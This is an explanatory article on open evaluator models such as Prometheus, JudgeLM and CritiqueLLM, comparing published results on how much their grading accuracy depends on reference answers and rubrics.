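# How much open evaluator models depend on reference answers and rubrics

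## What an open evaluator is shown before it scores

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that reads an instruction and one or more responses to it, then scores a response or chooses between responses. Developers use judges because much of what language models write, such as a cover letter or an explanation of photosynthesis, has no single correct answer. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words a response shares with a reference answer, so they give low scores to good responses that use different words. Human graders do better, but they are slow and cost money. Since about 2023, the usual substitute for them has been a strong general model prompted to grade, at first mostly OpenAI's GPT-4.

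An open evaluator is a judge whose weights are public, so anyone can download, run and retrain it. The Prometheus models, trained specifically for grading, take as input a reference answer and a score rubric along with the instruction and the response. The reference answer is an example of a response that deserves the top score, and the rubric states what to assess and what each score means. Somebody has to supply both, so it matters in practice how well such a judge works without them. A rubric can serve many instructions, but each new instruction needs its own reference answer.

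### Why people train their own judge

GPT-4 could already grade against a custom rubric in 2023, but in *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) gave three reasons for building an open evaluator. OpenAI does not disclose how its models work, which leaves a research tool under one company's control. It also changes the models on its own schedule, so researchers may be unable to reproduce earlier grades. Finally, it charges for them, and running GPT-4 over 1,000 test items for four model variants in four sizes could cost more than $2,000. They added that developers may not want to send their own models' outputs to OpenAI.

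The dollar figure is three years old and prices have changed, but the complaint about versions still applies. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* lists gpt-4-0613, the version the Prometheus team compared its model with, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. OpenAI says that after shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface. Some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, but most people won't be able to rerun the original comparison.

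Open judges are still in use. *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), a toolkit for assessing AI tutors, uses Prometheus 2 as its main open judge and offers GPT-5 as the closed alternative. *RubriX* (2026) again argues for openness, this time against Jev, a hosted decision model whose owner has not released the weights.

### The prompt and the verdict

The first Prometheus is Llama-2-Chat, Meta's open chat model, fine-tuned on graded examples in sizes of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Its prompt opens with a task description, which includes the direction to assess the response "strictly based on the given score rubric, not evaluating in general". The prompt then gives the instruction, the response, a reference answer labelled as worth a 5, and the rubric, which consists of one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The model writes its feedback, then a fixed separator phrase, then a whole-number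 score. The feedback comes first so that it can work like chain-of-thought reasoning for the score.

An invented example, with every part filled in:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | My recipe says to bake at 350°F. What is that in Celsius, and how do I work it out? |
| Response | Multiply 350 by 5/9, which gives about 194, then subtract 32. Set your oven to 162°C. |
| Reference answer (score 5) | Subtract 32 from 350 to get 318, then multiply by 5/9. That gives about 177°C. Most dials have no mark for 177, so 175 or 180 will do. |
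| Rubric: criterion | Does the response give the right temperature and show the working, so that the reader could repeat it? |
| Score 1 | Wrong temperature, no working. |
| Score 2 | Wrong temperature, with working that contains an error. |
| Score 3 | Right temperature, no working. |
| Score 4 | Right temperature, with a step missing from the working. |
| Score 5 | Right temperature, with every step shown. |
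| Output: feedback | The response uses the right numbers in the wrong order. It should subtract 32 before multiplying by 5/9. The result is about 15 degrees too low, and a reader who repeats the method will make the same mistake every time. |
| Output: score | 2 |

Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Prometheus 2*, write the format as a function f: (i, r, a, e) → (v, s), where i is the instruction, r the response, a the reference answer, e the evaluation criteria, v the verbal feedback and s a score from 1 to 5. They call this direct assessment. Their models also do pairwise ranking, in which the model picks the better of two responses in the prompt. The rubric for ranking contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe.

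The project's materials differ on how necessary the reference answer is. The model card, prometheus-eval's *prometheus 7b v2.0*, lists it among four components the model "requires". In the accompanying software package, according to prometheus-eval's *API Reference*, the rubric is a required argument, the reference answer is optional, and the default template has no slot for it. A user who accepts the defaults therefore runs the judge without a reference answer, although every item in its direct-assessment training data included one.

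*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) gave two general models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, a prompt that follows the Prometheus wording almost line by line and includes a rubric but no reference answer. *RubriX* describes Ragas, an evaluation library in which the user also writes a rubric and may add a reference.

### How GPT-4 wrote the training data

Training an evaluator in this format requires thousands of graded responses with rubrics and reference answers. No such dataset existed, so Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate one, the Feedback Collection.

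They first wrote 50 rubrics by hand. They then showed GPT-4 four of these at random and asked it to write a new one, then paraphrase it so that the evaluator would not depend on particular wordings. Repeating this produced 1,000 rubrics. Some criteria are quite specific, such as whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss.

GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions for each rubric, 20,000 in all, to test the quality that the rubric describes, and wrote a reference answer along with each instruction. It was prompted to write an answer that would score a 5, was as detailed as possible unless the rubric was about brevity, and resembled what a well-prompted GPT-4 would normally write. A "reference answer" in this data is therefore GPT-4's attempt at a 5, and it can contain GPT-4's mistakes.

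In the last step, GPT-4 wrote five responses to each instruction, one for each score from 1 to 5, along with feedback explaining why each deserved its score. This produced 100,000 responses, with 20,000 at each score so that the evaluator would not learn to favour one number. The response at score 5 is a second top answer, distinct from the reference. The prompt also fixed the number of sentences to match the reference, because judges tend to reward length, and the evaluator would have learned to do the same from data in which better answers were longer.

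Two features of this procedure affect how to interpret later experiments. First, GPT-4 wrote each response to fit a score chosen beforehand, so the "correct" grade is the intended one, which the response may not deserve. Second, GPT-4 was given the reference answer when it wrote each response. A response written for a 2 may therefore look like the reference with specific faults added, and similarity to the reference could be a better clue to the score here than among responses from models that weren't given the reference.

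The team reused this material for Prometheus 2. They formed all ten possible pairs from the five responses to each instruction, and GPT-4 wrote new feedback comparing the two responses in each pair. The resulting Preference Collection has 200,000 items and the same 20,000 reference answers.

### Three jobs for a judge without aids

The argument for putting both aids in the prompt starts from what grading involves without them. With nothing except an instruction and a response, Kim and colleagues reason, a judge has to do three things:

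1. decide what matters in a response to this instruction;
2. work out what a good answer would be;
3. compare the response with that answer, on the points that matter.

The rubric takes over the first job and the reference answer the second, which leaves the judge with the comparison.

In the oven example, a judge without the rubric must decide whether to give credit for the working or accept a bare number. A judge without the reference must convert 350°F itself. If it makes the same mistake as the response, it will also get 162 and may well award a 5. A model that cannot solve a problem probably cannot grade solutions to it unaided, which is the main reason to expect a reference to help a small model.

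Rubrics and reference answers overlap more than the list suggests. A rubric can contain the answer, if its author writes "gives a temperature close to 177°C" into the description of a 5. A reference answer also hints at what matters. The one above mentions the markings on an oven dial, and a judge might mark down a response that omits them, although the rubric doesn't require them.

### How researchers measure a judge

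Every measure of a judge compares its verdicts with a standard, usually human verdicts, a stronger model's verdicts or an answer key. The choice of standard matters as much as the formula for measuring agreement, because a judge can agree closely with GPT-4 by sharing GPT-4's errors.

For scores from 1 to 5 the common measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It takes each score's distance from its own grader's average, multiplies the judge's distance by the human's for each response, adds up the products, and divides by a term that keeps the result in range:

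r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Suppose a person scores four responses 2, 3, 4 and 5. A judge that scores them 2, 4, 3 and 5 swaps the middle two, and its correlation with the person's scores is r = 4/5 = 0.8. A judge that scores them 1, 2, 3 and 4 gets r = 1, although every score is one point too low. Correlation measures how closely the judge's spacing of the responses matches the person's, so uniform harshness doesn't lower it.

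Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the response that people preferred. Guessing at random would get about 50%. A judge that scores each response separately may give both the same score, and researchers then have to count the pair as a miss or, as Kim and colleagues did in the first paper, sample new scores until one response wins.

Four further measures apply when each answer is either right or wrong. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are correct and 20 are wrong. A judge accepts 76 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones, and rejects the rest. Its plain accuracy counts the 76 correct answers it accepted and the 10 wrong ones it rejected, which gives (76 + 10)/100 = 86%. That is only 6 points more than the 80% a judge would get by accepting every answer.

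| Measure | The judge above | A judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 86% | 80% |
| False acceptance rate | 50% | 100% |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 72.5% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.51 | 0 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge marks correct, here 10 of 20. The false rejection rate is the share of correct answers that it marks wrong, here 4 of 80. The false acceptance rate is especially important when developers use a judge's scores to train another model, because that model can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

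Balanced accuracy averages the judge's accuracy on correct answers (95%) and on wrong ones (50%), so the two count equally even when most answers are correct.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. It is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and answer key were unrelated but kept their overall rates of "correct" and "wrong". The judge accepts 86% of answers and the key accepts 80%, so p_e = 0.86 × 0.80 + 0.14 × 0.20 = 0.716. With p_o = 0.86, kappa is (0.86 − 0.716)/(1 − 0.716), or about 0.51.

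### Two ways to take an aid away

Researchers can test what a reference answer contributes by removing it at either of two points, but the results mean different things.

In a training ablation, researchers retrain the evaluator from the same starting model on data that lacks one component. The first Prometheus paper does this for the rubric, the feedback and the reference answer in turn. Removing the reference answers helps a builder estimate how good an evaluator the same base model and dataset could produce without them.

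In test-time removal, the experimenter deletes the reference answer from a trained evaluator's prompt and has it score the same responses again, without changing its weights. Kim and colleagues did this with Prometheus 2 and several general models in the second paper. The test helps show what a user loses by running the evaluator without a reference answer.

An evaluator can do worse when the reference is removed at test time for two reasons. It no longer has the information in the reference, and it was trained to rely on one, with little or no practice on prompts that lack it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator's scores correlate with human scores at 0.60 with a reference and 0.40 without it, while a second evaluator, trained and tested without references, reaches 0.50. Roughly half of the first evaluator's loss then comes from missing information and half from its training.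 Someone who saw only the drop from 0.60 to 0.40 might think that judging without a reference loses twice as much accuracy as it has to. General models offer a partial check because they weren't trained specifically to grade against a reference, so their losses should mostly reflect the missing information.

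## The case for the reference answer: the Prometheus experiments

Kim and colleagues call it "a natural proposition" that a judge probably can't grade solutions to a problem it can't solve. A judge that has a reference answer doesn't need to solve the problem itself.

If this is true, a small judge could grade work that it couldn't produce, much as an answer key lets a tutor mark homework in a subject they have half forgotten. The team's main claim also depends on it, since they say Prometheus grades about as well as GPT-4 when it has both a rubric and a reference answer. They accept that Prometheus can run without a reference but advise users to prepare one for every instruction, despite the extra work.

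If this argument is right, removing the reference should make a judge worse, especially when the judge is bad at the task itself. The team measured the overall decline in 2023 and again in 2024. They never broke the results down by how well the judge could do the task, although their figures for stronger and weaker judges give some idea of whether this matters.

### Retraining the first Prometheus without references

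In 2023, Kim and colleagues ran the training ablation on the 7B model. They measured how well each retrained evaluator's scores correlated with GPT-4's on three test sets.

Two of the test sets come from Feedback Bench, which GPT-4 wrote by the same procedure as the training data. One reuses the training rubrics with new instructions, and the other has 50 new rubrics. The third is Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 chat prompts for which the team wrote rubrics by hand. Its responses come from four chat models, including ChatGPT and Llama-2-Chat. The "correct" score on Feedback Bench is the one GPT-4 was prompted to write the response to match, while on Vicuna Bench it is the one GPT-4 gave when grading the response.

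| Left out of training | Feedback Bench, seen rubrics | Feedback Bench, unseen rubrics | Vicuna Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.860 | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Score rubric | 0.837 | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Written feedback | 0.668 | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Reference answer | 0.642 | 0.626 | 0.349 |

Removing the reference answer lowers performance the most in every column, and Kim and colleagues take this as support for their argument. The difference is clear on Feedback Bench, where the evaluator's performance drops by about 0.22 without references, compared with 0.02 (seen rubrics) or 0.10 (unseen rubrics) without the rubric.

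On Vicuna Bench the two losses are almost equal, at 0.108 for the reference and 0.102 for the rubric. With the benchmark's 320 responses, a correlation of about 0.4 has a standard error of roughly 0.05, so a difference of 0.006 is far too small to rank the two aids. The rubric therefore looks about as useful as the reference on the one test set whose responses came from ordinary models answering ordinary prompts.

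It isn't very surprising that the rubric has little effect when the evaluator has seen it in training. GPT-4 wrote each instruction to test a particular quality, so an evaluator trained on instructions for the same 1,000 criteria can often guess what to look for. Kim and colleagues suspect that the rubric matters more on other datasets because the evaluator can no longer guess.

Llama-2-Chat 7B, the model these evaluators were trained from, reached 0.463 on unseen rubrics and 0.175 on Vicuna Bench when it was given a rubric and reference but no further training. The evaluator trained without references reached 0.626 and 0.349. Training on graded examples therefore helped a good deal even without reference answers, and giving the small untrained model a reference did not make up for the lack of training.

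Even with the full set of aids, the 7B Prometheus model did not come close to GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench. Its scores correlated with GPT-4's at 0.457. When GPT-4 graded the same responses again, its new scores correlated with its old ones at 0.925.

### Taking the reference away from Prometheus 2

Prometheus 2 uses newer base models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the larger Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, both open models from Mistral AI. Kim and colleagues trained one copy of each to score single responses and another to rank pairs, then merged the two copies' weights. In an appendix, they report an experiment that removes the reference answer at test time. They compared the model's scores with human ones, which is a better test than measuring agreement with GPT-4.

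They used two benchmarks. The first is *FLASK* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2023), which contains 1,740 instructions from 122 existing datasets, including a set of maths word problems and a large collection of exam questions. The reference answers come from the same datasets. Graders score each response from 1 to 5 on each skill the instruction calls for. There are twelve skills in all, including logical correctness, factuality and readability. Humans scored responses to 200 of the instructions.

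The second benchmark, BiGGen Bench, covers reasoning, planning, tool use, safety and several other capabilities. Its makers, many of them from the Prometheus team, wrote a separate rubric for every item. The experiment used 2,840 human judgments from the benchmark, leaving out its multilingual tasks.

| Judge | FLASK, with reference | FLASK, without | BiGGen, with reference | BiGGen, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
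| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.374 | 0.331 | 0.310 | 0.305 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.386 | 0.377 | 0.322 | 0.320 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 0.545 | 0.425 | 0.455 | 0.403 |
| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 0.555 | 0.411 | 0.472 | 0.424 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.252 | 0.236 |
| GPT-4-1106 | 0.679 | 0.616 | 0.599 | 0.554 |

Every judge did worse without the reference on both benchmarks. The two Prometheus models lost the most, 0.120 and 0.144 on FLASK and about 0.05 each on BiGGen Bench. GPT-4-1106 lost 0.063 on FLASK and 0.045 on BiGGen Bench.

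However, some of the FLASK figures need a correction. The paper labels them all as Pearson correlations, but the with-reference figures for Mistral, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 match the Spearman correlations it gives elsewhere. (Spearman's measure compares the order in which two graders rank the responses, not the spacing between scores.) The with-reference Pearson figures are 0.377, 0.420 and 0.450. It isn't clear which measure the without-reference figures for these models use. If they are Pearson correlations, Mixtral lost 0.043 on FLASK instead of 0.009, and GPT-3.5 lost 0.096 instead of 0.020. We therefore can't conclude from the published figures that general models lose very little on FLASK.

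Prometheus may have lost more on FLASK than on BiGGen Bench for at least two reasons. FLASK draws on datasets in which many questions have a settled answer, and a judge that doesn't know the answer needs the reference. FLASK also has one general rubric per skill, whereas each BiGGen Bench rubric is specific to an item and may reveal part of a good answer, so a judge that loses the reference would still have some of the same information. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the benchmarks differ in both respects.

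Ye and colleagues had already tested the June 2023 version of GPT-4 without the reference answer. Its correlation with human scores fell from 0.732 to 0.566. Removing the rubric lowered the correlation only to 0.696, and stopping GPT-4 from writing a rationale before the score lowered it only to 0.683. The drop of 0.166 without the reference is more than twice the 0.063 drop for GPT-4-1106 on the same benchmark. Both the model version and the prompt changed between the two experiments, so we can't conclude that a better model caused the smaller drop.

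### What the training added

Prometheus 2 can be compared with its base models to examine what it learned from training. If training had only made the models better graders in general, it should have helped about equally with and without a reference answer in the prompt.

It didn't. On the published FLASK figures, training added 0.171 to the 7B model's correlation when the prompt had a reference and 0.094 when it had none. For the 8x7B model the gains were 0.169 and 0.034. Using the proper Pearson figures for the base models lowers the with-reference gains to 0.168 and 0.135, which leaves the pattern in place. It also appears on BiGGen Bench, though less strongly:

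| Gain over the base model | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, FLASK | 0.168 | 0.094 |
| 8x7B, FLASK | 0.135 | 0.034 |
| 7B, BiGGen Bench | 0.145 | 0.098 |
| 8x7B, BiGGen Bench | 0.150 | 0.104 |

So the training partly taught the models how to use a reference. This accounts for about a third of the gain on BiGGen Bench and, for the larger model on FLASK, about three quarters.

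Kim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different comparison. Prometheus 2 without a reference still beats its base model with one, and they infer that training taught the models to ground their judgments in the reference. But because the model grades well without a reference, the comparison seems instead to support the view that it learned something else useful, perhaps how to apply a rubric or how to space its scores as GPT-4 does.

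In three of four comparisons, Prometheus 2 without a reference answer beats its base model with one. The 7B model beats Mistral on FLASK (0.425 against 0.377) and on BiGGen Bench (0.403 against 0.310). The 8x7B model beats Mixtral on BiGGen Bench (0.424 against 0.322), but on FLASK it scores 0.411, slightly below Mixtral's Pearson correlation of 0.420. Someone who has no reference answers therefore still does better with Prometheus 2 than with its base model, except perhaps when using the larger model on FLASK.

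It's harder to tell whether training with reference answers made Prometheus 2 dependent on them. The model may only have become better at comparing a response with a reference, or it may also not have learned to judge without one. Either would produce the results in the table above, but only the second would give a user a reason to retrain the model without references.

Finding out would require training and testing a version of Prometheus 2 without references. The 2023 ablation did this for the older model, but the team didn't also run the complete older model without references on those test sets, so neither paper has both numbers for the same evaluator.

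### A weak judge may not be able to use the answer

Among the general models in the Prometheus 2 experiment, a reference answer helped GPT-4 more than it helped the weaker Mistral and Mixtral. On BiGGen Bench, it raised GPT-4-1106's correlation by 0.045, but Mistral's by only 0.005 and Mixtral's by 0.002. GPT-4 also gained more on FLASK, whichever correlation one uses for Mistral and Mixtral. These results don't fit the idea that references help mainly because the judge no longer has to solve the task itself, since the weakest solvers should then benefit most.

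The most likely explanation is that comparing a response with a reference answer also takes ability. A judge has to recognise that two differently worded steps are the same, or that a small difference between two programs is a serious bug. A correct answer in the prompt won't help a model much if it can't do this.

The first Prometheus paper includes an example of how this can go wrong. One Vicuna Bench prompt asks for a C++ program that counts how often a given word appears in a file. The response, from the open model WizardLM, stores the target word in a variable and then reads each word of the file into that same variable. It then compares the variable with itself, so the program counts every word in the file. GPT-4 identified the error and gave the program a 3. Prometheus described the program as correct, efficient and well documented, and gave it a 5. The standard prompt for this benchmark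 includes a reference answer, so Prometheus should have had a program to compare the response with.

The team also trained an evaluator from Code-Llama, Meta's model for programming. It gave the same program a 3, matching GPT-4's score, but missed GPT-4's reason for that score. Its feedback described the program's word count as correct and took off marks for error handling and documentation.

GPT-4-1106 without a reference also did better than any open judge with one. It reached 0.616 on FLASK and 0.554 on BiGGen Bench, while the best Prometheus model reached 0.555 and 0.472 with the reference.

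None of this refutes the argument for references, because a model may be too weak both to solve a problem and to use the solution. In that case, the reference can't help until training has made the model better at comparing, which would explain why the trained evaluators gained so much more from references than their base models did. But the size of the loss isn't a simple measure of how much a judge needs the reference, because it also depends on how well the judge can use it. These models all date from 2023 or 2024, and current ones can solve far more of the problems in such benchmarks, so the exact sizes may not hold for them.

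### When GPT-4 writes both the answer and the grade

The largest losses in the 2023 ablation are on Feedback Bench, but they may be misleading. GPT-4 saw the reference answer when it wrote each response, as it did for the training data, so an evaluator could infer the score from how closely the response resembled the reference.

In the oven example, GPT-4, shown the reference and asked for a response worth a 4, might write, "Subtract 32 from 350 and convert, which gives about 177°C." Even a judge that couldn't convert temperatures could detect that this is the reference with a step missing and give it a 4. Another model that hadn't seen the reference might add 40 to 350, multiply by 5/9 and subtract 40. This also gives about 177°C, but the working looks nothing like the reference, so a judge that had learned to score by similarity to the reference would mark it down.

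On Feedback Bench's unseen rubrics, Prometheus 7B's scores correlated with GPT-4's target scores at 0.847, compared with 0.743 for GPT-4 when it graded the same responses. Because the small model predicted GPT-4's targets better than GPT-4 did, it has probably learned regularities in how GPT-4 writes this kind of data. Kim and colleagues reasonably say that this result is natural for a model they fine-tuned on the same distribution, but likeness to the reference may be one of the regularities it learned.

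The results on Vicuna Bench, where the responses came from models that hadn't seen the reference, don't settle whether Prometheus uses the reference as a shortcut. Removing the reference lowers the correlation by about half as much there as on the other two test sets (0.108 against about 0.22), as we would expect if a shortcut had stopped working. But the full model's correlation is also about half as high on Vicuna Bench, so the proportional drop is roughly a quarter on all three test sets. The smaller absolute drop may only mean that Prometheus is worse at Vicuna Bench in general.

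A better check would measure how well simple word overlap with the reference predicts the target scores on Feedback Bench. Ye and colleagues found that ROUGE-L, a word-overlap metric, correlates with human scores at just 0.289 on FLASK. A much higher figure on Feedback Bench would suggest that the shortcut exists, although it wouldn't prove that Prometheus uses it. The first Prometheus paper doesn't include this test.

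Vicuna Bench has a different problem, because GPT-4 wrote both the reference answers and the scores that count as correct, and it consulted the references as it graded. One prompt asks why someone might prefer a small local shop to a large chain store even at higher prices, and the rubric asks for a balanced view. GPT-4 gave Vicuna's response a 4. It praised the balance of the six reasons, but noted that the response did not discuss what might favour chain stores, "as the reference answer did".

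Prometheus also gave a 4 and made a similar comparison with the reference. A judge without the reference would have had less reason to lower the score, since the question only asks about the small shop. It might have given a 5, a defensible score that would have counted as worse judging in the experiment. Some of the agreement between Prometheus and GPT-4 on Vicuna Bench may come from both models comparing responses with the same reference.

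Using human scores instead of GPT-4's doesn't fully remove this problem, because the FLASK protocol gives the reference answer to human graders as well as model graders. This is sensible for maths problems, where people need the right answer to grade reliably. But when a question has many good answers, the reference could bias human graders towards answers that resemble it, making a judge that doesn't see it look less accurate than it is.

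FLASK still gives the best evidence in these papers that a reference helps. The graders are people, the reference answers come from existing datasets instead of GPT-4, and the responses come from models that didn't have the reference to copy. The loss without the reference was 0.120 and 0.144 for the Prometheus 2 models, and 0.063 or 0.166 for GPT-4, depending on the version and setup. These aren't independent replications, though, because Seungone Kim and Minjoon Seo co-wrote all three papers.

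### The missing results on reasoning and facts

The argument that a judge can't grade a problem it can't solve applies best to problems with right answers, and the Prometheus experiments provide the least evidence about these. In the first paper's most striking result, Prometheus 13B's scores had a correlation of 0.897 with human scores, against 0.882 for GPT-4, but the study covered only 45 items and left out all coding and maths. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 is still hard to beat in those areas.

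The study also had no condition without a reference answer. In the first paper, the team withheld the reference only in the ablation and in some tests of Prometheus as a reward model. The correlation of 0.897 therefore shows that Prometheus can agree with people on a small set of non-technical tasks when it has both a reference and a rubric, but it doesn't measure how much the reference contributed.

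Neither removal experiment reports results separately for reasoning or factual questions. FLASK and BiGGen Bench both include reasoning problems and label their items by the abilities involved, so one could compute the loss separately for logical correctness, say, or factuality. But Kim and colleagues report a single correlation per benchmark for each judge, and Ye and colleagues pool all the skills in their figures for GPT-4 without a reference.

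The pooled figures may understate the loss on such questions. When Ye and colleagues tested how well models answer questions, the open 13B models Vicuna and WizardLM nearly matched GPT-3.5 on skills such as readability and conciseness, but fell well behind it on logical thinking and background knowledge. If judges of that size have the same weaknesses, they should need much more help to spot errors than to judge readability. An average loss of 0.120 could then combine a small loss on style with a much larger one on maths and facts. This is a guess based on how the models answer questions, but later researchers have measured the loss on factual questions directly.

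## The case for judging without a supplied reference

The Prometheus experiments show that judges do worse without a reference answer, but they don't show that this is inevitable. When reasoning can settle a question, a capable judge can work out everything the reference contains. For example, a judge that can correctly convert 350°F to Celsius gains little from being told that the answer is 177°C.

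On this view, a judge's need for a reference depends on its training and reasoning ability, both of which developers can improve. They can train it on prompts that lack a reference, let it work through the problem before giving a verdict, or have it write its own reference. The argument is weaker for plain facts, because a judge that never learned which year a band released its second album can't work it out by reasoning.

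### Training on prompts with and without references

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023), in *JudgeLM*, trained open judges of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters to choose between two answers. GPT-4 supplied the training verdicts, judging each pair once with a reference answer and once without. The team suspected that a judge trained on only one kind of prompt would do badly on the other, a problem they call format bias. Their remedy, reference drop, randomly replaces training examples that have a reference with versions that don't.

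They tested this on a 7B judge trained on 3,500 examples. The figures below are the percentage of pairs on which it agreed with GPT-4's verdicts, which the team had checked and re-annotated.

| Training examples | Tested without a reference | Tested with a reference |
|---|---|---|
| All without references | 75.87 | 73.09 |
| All with references | 75.69 | 80.15 |
| Mixed (reference drop) | 76.86 | 80.35 |

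The Prometheus papers lack this comparison, which only partly supports the idea of format bias. The judge trained with references lost about 4.5 points when they were removed, which left its score nearly the same as that of the judge trained without them (75.69 against 75.87). Almost all of the loss therefore came from the missing information rather than from its training.

The judge trained without references also did worse when it was given one, and its bias towards the first answer rose from 20% of pairs to 29%. GPT-3.5 and two judges from other teams, PandaLM and Auto-J, agreed with GPT-4 less often when they had a reference. It seems that a judge has to learn to use a reference, which fits the large gains Prometheus 2 made from training when a reference was in the prompt.

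Reference drop produced one judge that works in both conditions, but the gap between them was still 3.5 points. It narrowed in larger models trained on more data. Zhu and colleagues also trained plain versions on up to 100,000 examples without references, and these did better still:

| Size | Plain judge, no reference | Mixed training, no reference | Mixed training, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
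| 7B | 83.71 | 81.11 | 84.08 |
| 13B | 85.87 | 84.33 | 85.47 |
| 33B | 90.06 | 89.03 | 89.32 |

At 13B and 33B, the plain judge without a reference agreed with GPT-4 slightly more often than the mixed judge with a reference. This is about the strongest evidence for reference-free training, but it has two weaknesses. First, the mixed judges also trained on pairs in swapped order, so references aren't the only difference between the judges. Second, agreement is measured against GPT-4's judgments, and GPT-4 scored most pairs differently when given a reference, so some of the agreement may come from shared errors.

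The results are much less favourable when judges are compared with human scores. In *CritiqueLLM*, Ke, Wen and colleagues (2023) tested several judges on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark that covers writing, maths, logic and five other kinds of task. For each instruction, they calculated the Pearson correlation between a judge's scores and human scores across the responses, then averaged the correlations over all instructions.

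| Judge | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM 13B | 0.450 | 0.170 |
| CritiqueLLM 6B | 0.555 | 0.366 |
| ChatGPT | 0.443 | 0.292 |
| GPT-4 | 0.629 | 0.523 |

JudgeLM lost more than half its correlation without references, even though it was trained to accept prompts that lack them. Its base model, Vicuna, works mainly in English, so JudgeLM may have struggled to judge Chinese responses without an example of a good one. Whatever the cause, the training didn't make it good at judging unfamiliar material without a reference.

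Ke and colleagues trained CritiqueLLM to address this problem. They noticed that judges without a reference write vague critiques that barely distinguish one response from another. They therefore had GPT-4 write each critique with a reference, then rewrite it to remove direct comparisons with the reference while keeping the details. For the oven response, "the reference gives 177°C, but the response gives 162°C" might become "162°C is too low, because the correct figure is 177°C". They fine-tuned a 6B model on about 12,100 single-response critiques of each kind, plus a smaller set of pairwise ones.

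The resulting model beat every other open judge tested in both conditions, but it lost 0.189 without the reference, compared with 0.106 for GPT-4. Its agreement with people in pairwise comparison fell from 70.6% to 58.8%. The rewriting method is also risky because it teaches a small model to write as if it knew the answer, when at test time it may not.

In one experiment, ChatGPT revised its own responses using CritiqueLLM's reference-free critiques, and GPT-4 scored the revisions with a reference. The average score rose from 6.385 to 6.530, with a large gain on professional knowledge. But scores fell from 5.318 to 5.136 on logic and from 6.160 to 6.000 on maths. When Ke and colleagues checked the failures by hand, they found misleading critiques of the reasoning. GPT-4's critiques lowered the logic score even more, to 4.455.

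The reference matters much less for someone who only wants to rank models. When Ke and colleagues averaged each model's scores over the whole benchmark, CritiqueLLM's correlation with human scores was 0.995 with references and 0.954 without. There were only eight models, but errors on individual responses tend to cancel out in an average.

More recent open evaluators often treat the reference as optional. *M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the Prometheus 2 data to more languages and included a reference in only half of the new examples, though the original English examples all kept theirs. The ablations varied the base model, the kind of training data and the number of languages, but not the share of examples with references, so the results can't show whether half is a good proportion.

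The M-Prometheus paper tested judges without references on translated passages from books. It scored them with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when the judge puts more pairs of translations in the same order as people do. M-Prometheus 7B reached 0.435, compared with 0.394 for GPT-4o and 0.125 for Prometheus 2 7B. Much of this performance came from training on the task. Adding examples of translation grading to the older Prometheus 2 data raised a 7B judge from 0.284 to 0.422.

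Switching the base model from Mistral to Qwen2.5 also raised the score, from 0.075 to 0.284, with the Prometheus 2 training data unchanged. All of that data includes references, so a better base model can improve reference-free judging even without training examples of it. Translation may be an unusually easy case, though, because a bilingual judge can work out from the source text what a good translation should say.

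### Working out the answer before the verdict

If a judge needs a reference mainly because it hasn't solved the problem, the obvious fix is to let it try to solve the problem before judging. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested this with Qwen 3, a family of open models that can answer directly or write out their reasoning first. The judges chose between pairs of responses from RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, and saw every pair in both orders. In one condition, the prompt included a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

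Accuracy on the benchmark's Reasoning category, which consists of maths and code, was as follows:

| Qwen 3 size | Direct verdict | Direct verdict with reference | Thinking, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 51.53 | 50.11 | 70.32 |
| 1.7B | 65.79 | 74.41 | 86.92 |
| 4B | 77.06 | 85.65 | 96.08 |

Thinking helped the 1.7B and 4B models more than twice as much as the reference did. The smallest model gained almost 19 points from thinking but nothing from the reference, perhaps because comparing a response with an answer also takes ability. For the 4B model, thinking took only about 2.5 times as much computation as a direct verdict, compared with 1.6 times when using the reference.

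Thinking had limits on other tasks. On Chat Hard, a category of deliberately difficult comparisons, it raised the 4B model's score from 60.09 to 78.78, compared with 70.34 when the model had the reference. But the 0.6B model stayed below 50% there in every setup the team tested. On safety questions, the reference helped the 4B model more than thinking did (90.00 compared with 87.70).

These results show that a small judge can do without a reference on many maths and coding problems. Jayarao and colleagues didn't test thinking and references together, so the results don't show whether a reference would also help a judge that thinks. Claude's references may also have contained mistakes, so a verified answer might have helped more. On the maths and coding problems, thinking left the 4B model with so few errors that a reference could hardly have improved it, so harder problems would be a more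 informative test.

JudgeBench is harder. The judge has to identify the better of two responses to a question on knowledge, reasoning, maths or coding. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested judges on 350 pairs written by GPT-4o, and counted a verdict as correct only if the judge chose the better response with the pair shown in both orders. Random guessing would score about 25%.

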